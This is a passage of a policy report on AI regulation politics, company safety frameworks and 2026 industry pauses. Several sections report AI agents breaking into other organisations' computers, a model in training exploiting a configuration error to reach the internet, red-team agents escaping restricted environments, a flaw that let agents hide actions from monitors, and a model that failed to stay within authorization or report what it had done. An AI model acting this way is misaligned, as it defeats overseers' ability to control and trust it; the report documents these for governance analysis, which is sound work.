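Trump's successor could revoke his order on taking office in January 2029, as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. That would end the Task Force's mandate and the threat to broadband money, but Colorado's impact assessments and Utah's bill would return only if the two legislatures passed them again.

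## Election spending on AI regulation in 2025 and 2026

While the White House was pressing state legislators to drop AI rules, some of the industry's richest backers began spending money to influence which legislators were elected. They mainly used super PACs, political committees that may take unlimited donations from individuals, companies, unions and other committees and spend the money on advertisements for or against candidates. A super PAC must act independently of the candidates it helps and report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but those donors can include non-profits that keep their own donors secret.

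### How campaign money can change a law without a vote on it

Opponents of a rule can spend money to get its sponsor out of office. This may also deter other legislators, who will wonder whether a similar bill would bring the same spending into their own races. If enough of them decide not to introduce one, there is no bill for a governor to veto or Congress to preempt, and no recorded vote to show that the spending had an effect. Donors can also gain influence by helping candidates win. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's spending can decide whether a new officeholder supports a proposal that the donors oppose.

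The cryptocurrency industry used this method in the 2024 elections. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

Political spending is usually more effective for the side trying to block a law, because a federal bill is much easier to stop or dilute than to pass, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This helps AI companies that want to avoid a strict federal law but hinders them if they want Congress to preempt state laws, which also requires passing a bill.

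### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News, in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, that the candidates it backs understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Citation Needed's political money tracker, *Leading the Future*, describes the group's aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The group passes most of its money to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones.

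The network said early on that donors had committed $140 million, and Fox News reported that it had raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its filings list much less. The committee's year-end report to the FEC (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for 2025, and its next report lists another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. By 14 October the total was just under $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), so the committee had taken in less than $1 million since the end of March. It had $23.8 million left after paying out $52.2 million, about $47 million of which went to other committees. Adding those transfers to the other committees' own spending counts the same money twice.

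Outsiders also struggle to see where the money ended up. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

Public First is on the other side. Brad Carson of ARI, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. It consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic (2026) has announced that it gave the group $40 million and barred it from using the money to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may have little effect, since a gift that pays for public education leaves more of other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money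 to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Anthropic now wants more from governments than it did in 2024, when it objected to letting California enforce SB 1047 before any harm had occurred. When it announced its second gift, it said transparency alone was not enough and governments should eventually be able to block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Critics cited in Citation Needed's *Networks* suspect the company of pushing policies that would benefit its business.

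| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Total reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending for or against federal candidates in FEC records | $37.3 million by late November | $20.8 million by July |
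| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The reported totals are higher than the federal records partly because those records omit some spending. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Neither network was among the year's largest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave $486 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026).

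Win counts are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Most of the advertisements were also not about AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online campaigns. She found that Leading the Future's money had paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their messages to each party's voters. Voters' response to an advertisement that never mentions AI isn't evidence of their views on AI rules, though the candidate will still know who paid for it.

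### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Think Big, part of Leading the Future's network, spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all the money the network spent opposing candidates.

Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, according to NDTV Profit, and Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules. Sledge, working from federal records, found that the two opposing networks spent $21.3 million combined, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. On any of these counts, Bores's allies outspent Think Big by more than 3 to 2.

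Think Big ran advertisements attacking Bores over, among other things, his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic super PAC, told voters in an advertisement that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and had targeted Bores because he had stood up to them before. So although the donors had entered the race because of AI, voters were hearing mostly about immigration and billionaires.

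Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked, came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry did not target him in the same way, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. After winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

The result does not show whether the advertisements caused Bores to lose. He faced several strong opponents, including Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and the attacks also brought him attention and a great deal of money. The race is also poor evidence that voters punished a candidate for regulating AI, because the winner had backed the same act.

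### Doug Fiefia and the other sponsors

On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Fiefia is the author of HB 286, the frontier AI bill that the White House had opposed four months earlier.

Broadband Breakfast mentions no outside campaign against Fiefia, so his race, unlike Bores's, didn't test whether a sponsor could survive $8 million of attacks. Voters may also have chosen him for a law he wrote that lets people move their data between social networks, or for reasons unrelated to technology.

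| Sponsor | Rule | Race in 2026 | Money from the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | New York's RAISE Act | US House, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against; at least $13 million for | Lost |
| Doug Fiefia | Utah's HB 286 | State senate, Republican primary | None reported | Won |
| Scott Wiener | California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | US House | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
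| Manny Rutinel | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | US House | Public First supported him; sum not reported | Won |

Three of these four sponsors won, but the sample is tiny, and Leading the Future ran no comparable campaign against any of the winners. Rutinel's race is the best evidence that a candidate can run on AI rules, because he made his record on them central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

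The networks also backed candidates who lost. Leading the Future's affiliates spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned on technology issues, including protecting children online. Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Republicans lost widely that year, so her position on data centres may have made no difference.

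### The November midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, to 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, they also gained six governorships, including Texas and Georgia.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks this down into 23 per cent who said "crucial" and 33 per cent who said "major", but describes the question as being about data centres alone. Data centres may raise local electricity bills, and 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Voters can hold that position without having any view on safety audits or incident reports,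 and a question that combines AI and data centres can't show which of the two influenced them. Two-thirds of voters also said AI would do society more harm than good, which is closer to a view of the technology but doesn't show support for any particular rule.

Local ballots are firmer evidence because voters decided on particular restrictions. The Free Press Journal cites a count of 41 measures on data centres in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in all but one. Trackers disagree on the exact number, but voters clearly tended to oppose the industry. None of the listed measures was about whether frontier developers should publish safety frameworks.

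Other issues probably influenced more votes. Voters' top concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, and the Hindustan Times attributes the Democratic wave to discontent over the economy and Trump's performance. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, turned against data centres during the year and said the state would stop issuing permits for them, but he still lost. Voters may not have believed him, since his opponent called it a pause "in name only", but data centres are hard to see as the only reason for his defeat.

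Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, surveyed 1,033 registered voters on 19–22 June, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Its opening question was "How much have you seen, read, or heard recently about each of the following?" For AI, 48 per cent answered "a lot" and 36 per cent "some". For data centres, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. These answers suggest that most voters were familiar with AI months before the election, which makes it a usable campaign issue. However, they measure attention rather than support for regulation, so they don't show whether voters would defend SB 53 or the RAISE Act against repeal. Questions about specific duties would be more informative.

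### What the new majorities have promised

So far, leading Democrats have promised investigations more readily than laws. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote on election night that officials would need "to plant new forests" for the paper to print all their subpoenas. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the majority. According to Lau and colleagues, the oversight plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic commission on AI and received help from Public First, however, promised federal transparency and technical standards.

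Democrats have not agreed on which committee would write an AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. An investigation, unlike a new law, needs neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. It may reveal what a company knew about an incident, but it creates no new duty for the company to report future incidents.

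### Whether money deters legislators

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of working on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bores thought so too. Think Big's choice of target supports their view, because it spent heavily against the law's sponsor but not against its co-sponsor.

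But there is little sign that legislators stopped proposing rules. By EPIC's count, the number of state AI bills kept rising in 2026, after Leading the Future had launched. A month after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Neither fact is conclusive, because most state bills have nothing to do with frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act contained the preemption that Leading the Future's donors wanted, so its sponsors had less reason to fear them.

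The size of the fund also limits the threat. Leading the Future had $23.8 million left in mid-October, enough for fewer than three campaigns like the $8.2 million one against Bores. But state legislative races cost far less, and state legislators wrote all the existing frontier safety laws. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He may be right about Congress in 2027, but a state legislator in a low-profile primary is more vulnerable to a sudden burst of advertising.

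Sponsors could also leave audits or a release ban out of a bill to avoid attracting election spending against them. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing drafts or persuading legislators to admit it. Money plausibly deters legislators, but this is unproven, and the evidence from 2026 suggests it has no large effect on the number of bills.

### Whether attacks on sponsors backfire

Leading the Future lost support because of the attack on Bores. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

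The network then became more cautious. Five days before the vote, Sledge reported that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Bores's race was probably only part of the cause, since general anger about data centres would have encouraged the same caution even if he had never run.

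Some candidates the network helped did not adopt its views either. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the advertisement Koltai described, called for federal guardrails.

Bores still lost, and the backlash might not help the next sponsor. Public First spent at least $13 million on his primary, and it cannot do that for every state legislator who proposes an audit. The Democratic National Committee has since drawn up a rule that would require candidates in its 2028 presidential primary to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups before they could join the party's debates, but the rule would not cover races like Bores's. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

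## Company safety frameworks: rules the developer can rewrite

Campaign money can influence who writes AI laws, but a developer can change its own safety framework without a legislative vote. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. How companies have treated these frameworks is the closest evidence available of how well a consolidated project's internal safety governance might hold up.

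The comparison is imperfect because the companies have competitors. A company can justify loosening a rule by pointing to a less careful rival, while a project with no domestic rivals could point only to foreign ones. Competition also gives unhappy employees somewhere else to work, which helped decide the 2023 fight over who ran OpenAI.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and called it a "living document." Under that version, OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower.

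The company replaced those ratings in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

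The 2025 version also added a way to lower these requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a system and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

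The conditions do limit OpenAI, but they still allow large cuts to its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 per cent. Attackers would mostly use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 60 per cent would do little extra harm. If other developers had similar clauses, each reduction could justify the next. OpenAI would make the assessment itself, and no outsider could overrule it.

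Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that it would deal with the risk through its usage policies. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and left the response to Critical capabilities unsettled. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it described its safeguards for Astra, its most capable model, in August and September 2026.

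Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has weakened its safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety levels that became stricter as models became more capable. In wording quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Earlier versions let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the pledge was less firm than many readers assumed.

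Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers what Anthropic will do if its rivals are less careful. Without a significant lead over them, the company would no longer stop.

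Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

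This is a strong argument for a regulatory floor but a weaker one for dropping the pledge, because every developer can make it about the others. A pause at a leading company might also have given its rivals less to copy and less reason to hurry. And Anthropic bears some responsibility for the lack of regulation it complained about, because it had asked California to limit enforcement of SB 1047, though it later supported SB 53.

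In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but he wrote, "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." SB 53 was already in force. It requires the company to publish and follow a framework, but the framework doesn't have to promise a pause.

A company can also keep its voluntary promises separate from the document it writes for regulators. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If California's attorney general can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI could abandon those extra practices without risking a fine.

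### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A board of directors can, in principle, stop executives from weakening a company's safety rules. OpenAI's board was unusually independent in 2023. A non-profit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and the non-profit's directors owed their duty to its mission, so investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

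On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair, resigned from the company the same day.

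Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI had been planning a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

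The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and, as far as anyone has established, used it correctly. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors lost because nearly all of the company's employees would have left if the dismissal had stood.

This is an imperfect test of whether a safety-minded board can prevail. WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make the dispute partly about safety. The directors also handled the dismissal badly, naming two interim chief executives in three days and never giving employees a convincing explanation. A board that could show its staff evidence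 of a dangerous model might have kept more of their support.

But a board trying to stop a profitable release would face the same opposition from investors, and its employees could still find jobs elsewhere. In a consolidated project, employees would have no domestic rival to join, so a threat to leave together would be less effective. This would make it easier for directors to enforce caution, but also to ignore staff who wanted more of it.

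### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safety rules in the summer of 2026, after agents built on their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced most of its first measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic followed on 31 August with the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The companies stopped some work, much of it reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

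| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
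| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, reported 24 November | One stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, and some tests with internet access | Not announced |

The companies made these decisions themselves, and no government ordered them to stop. OpenAI did not name the person or committee responsible in its August and September posts. Under its 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

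Besides stopping work, OpenAI isolated its training systems more thoroughly from the internet and from one another, and began monitoring models' reasoning and actions in more of its research. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work required, which a less careful rival could use for its models instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening as models improved, and not simply a reaction to the attack.

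#### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the first test of the framework's strictest rule. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

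The 2025 framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued those that met its new security requirements. It could argue that these requirements were adequate safeguards, so it no longer needed to stop everything. But OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described that update as future work. OpenAI was therefore deciding what safeguards a Critical model needed while also deciding whether Astra had them.

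#### The September pause has ended

On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of AI agents to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

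OpenAI used the pause to make lasting changes. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a new "Control Room" system can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that Reuters reported had been due in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In a statement quoted by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

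OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned release for safety. OpenAI made it while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and both companies were competing for the same business customers. But the sacrifice was modest, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and got GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.1 fell short and GPT-6.2 did not, and no outside body had to approve either decision.

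OpenAI has since described such delays as normal practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, it wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release, and that these requirements slow releases.

Employees at both companies want some decisions to go further. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions spoke to Axios in November. Some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers could control them reliably. Neither company had committed to a general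 halt.

### Outside evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

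An evaluator inside the company could spot problems that never appear in a published report. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

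The evaluators found weaknesses that OpenAI needed to fix, but relied on the company to tell them whether it had. The pledges give evaluators no legal right to continued access, so a company could end it after an unwelcome finding, although it would probably have to explain why in public. An auditor under Illinois's law will be in a stronger position, because the law will require large developers to have one from 2028.

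### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long.

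Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It would monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they were hacking other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent auditor or evaluator would also assess it. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

No government can enforce the accord, so it is not a binding rule. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, give the auditor little access and still claim to have kept its word.

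A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an outside auditor might face an FTC case for deceiving customers. The case would punish the false claim, but the company could still go without an auditor if it admitted this.

Even so, the accord could make a binding rule easier to pass. The signatories have accepted outside assessment in principle, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 to reduce opposition. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But opponents of legislation can also cite the accord to argue that Congress has no need to require what companies already do.

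### How quickly company rules change

Companies tightened and loosened their rules much faster than governments changed laws. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within days of the September incident and resumed 11 days after stopping. California took about nine months to pass SB 53, which took effect three months later. New York will start enforcing the RAISE Act in January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

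Laws also take time to undo. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after the governor signed it, and the EU needed eight months to postpone its high-risk rules. Congress has been trying to override state AI laws since May 2025 but has not yet passed a bill to do so. Anthropic, by contrast, ended its pause pledge by publishing a new version of its policy. It had issued three more versions by 26 May, according to its own list, for a total of four in about three months.

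Companies can change their own safety rules quickly, which is useful when a model escapes its controls. No legislature could have cut a training system off from the internet that week, and a statute that specified OpenAI's monitoring methods would soon have been out of date. But once the incident is no longer in the news, a company can easily loosen the rules it tightened.

A company's promise can still last longer than a legal requirement. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers. The pledge may have lasted partly because it was easy to keep while the company's models were less capable. Anthropic dropped it when competition made pausing alone look like a bigger disadvantage, which is also when the pledge would have been most useful.

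SB 53 does little to slow such changes. A company has 30 days after making a change to publish it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule weeks after the company has begun to follow it.

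## A single frontier project that oversees its own safety

No country has a single frontier AI project, so nobody can observe whether one would keep its safety rules longer than companies keep theirs. The best evidence comes from detailed proposals and from American nuclear history, where federal agencies built dangerous technology and oversaw its safety themselves.

### What proponents have in mind

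Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. He expects a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue, which only the richest companies and states could afford. His main model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds in a US-led programme that allies such as the UK, Canada and Norway help fund. He concedes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

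The US would host the computing clusters, and its national security agencies would guard them. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. Belfield thinks the allies would probably not get votes, because Washington would not risk being outvoted. The US would consult them, and they could withdraw if they disliked its decisions.

He compares this partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He argues that the allied project would be safer because allies and companies would want to see evidence before they paid, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in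 secret. But if the US makes the final decision, an ally that objects to a dangerous training run can only leave, and the run may go ahead without it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a more extreme case, in which the US government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise, but proposes seven safety features to make it less dangerous if it happens. The list is informed by semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed, who they were or which features they favoured, so the list has to rest on her arguments.

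### The seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse starts with how warnings would reach the project's leaders, because the technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous capability. The staff would report to the leaders every quarter, each time computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. An emergency channel would be modeled on CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

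Her pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board. The president could also order a halt.

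Pause protocols also include checkpoints, where the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The checkpoints would come before training a model, after the first phase of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. The board would have to approve each safety case by a supermajority, and the project would stop if the team couldn't make the case. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for models far beyond today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely.

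The third feature is the board itself, made up of civilian technical experts. Congress would give it legal power to approve or block both training at each new level of computing and the use of new models for research. She would confine it to technical safety and leave decisions about strategy and diplomacy to others, though she accepts that these areas overlap.

An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Another team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The proposal keeps this team separate from the people who manage the risks, because they would have reasons to want a low estimate.

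A geopolitics division would track progress in China and plan for crises, including a threat of war, the theft of a model and an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be independent of the teams building AGI, because they could win resources by exaggerating how close China was. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

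The verification project would develop ways, such as chips that block prohibited computations, to check whether other countries were obeying a treaty to limit AI. Without such checks, the US could not safely agree with China to slow down, even if both governments wanted to. Hastings-Woodhouse would put this work in a national laboratory, outside the main project.

Her last feature is a plan for automated research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The board would decide how much authority to give these systems and cap how much they could speed up the work. She estimates that if they made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on review to keep up.

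The project's leaders could remove some of these features more easily than others. Congress would have to amend a law to abolish the board's veto, but most of the reporting rules, pause thresholds and limits on automation would be internal policy. Leaders could raise a threshold or redefine an emergency without asking Congress, much as companies now rewrite their frameworks.

### Why a single project might keep its rules

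A consolidated project would largely remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause, because a team that spent longer on testing would not lose customers to another American lab. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the government could apply one set of pause thresholds to everyone, without worrying that the developer with the weakest safeguards would get ahead.

On this view, nobody inside the project would gain by cutting safety to beat a domestic competitor. The project would also write its own rules, so it would have no outside rules to lobby against. Much of the pressure that weakened SB 1047 and the RAISE Act came from companies that expected the bills to cost them money, and a single public project would have no such companies outside it.

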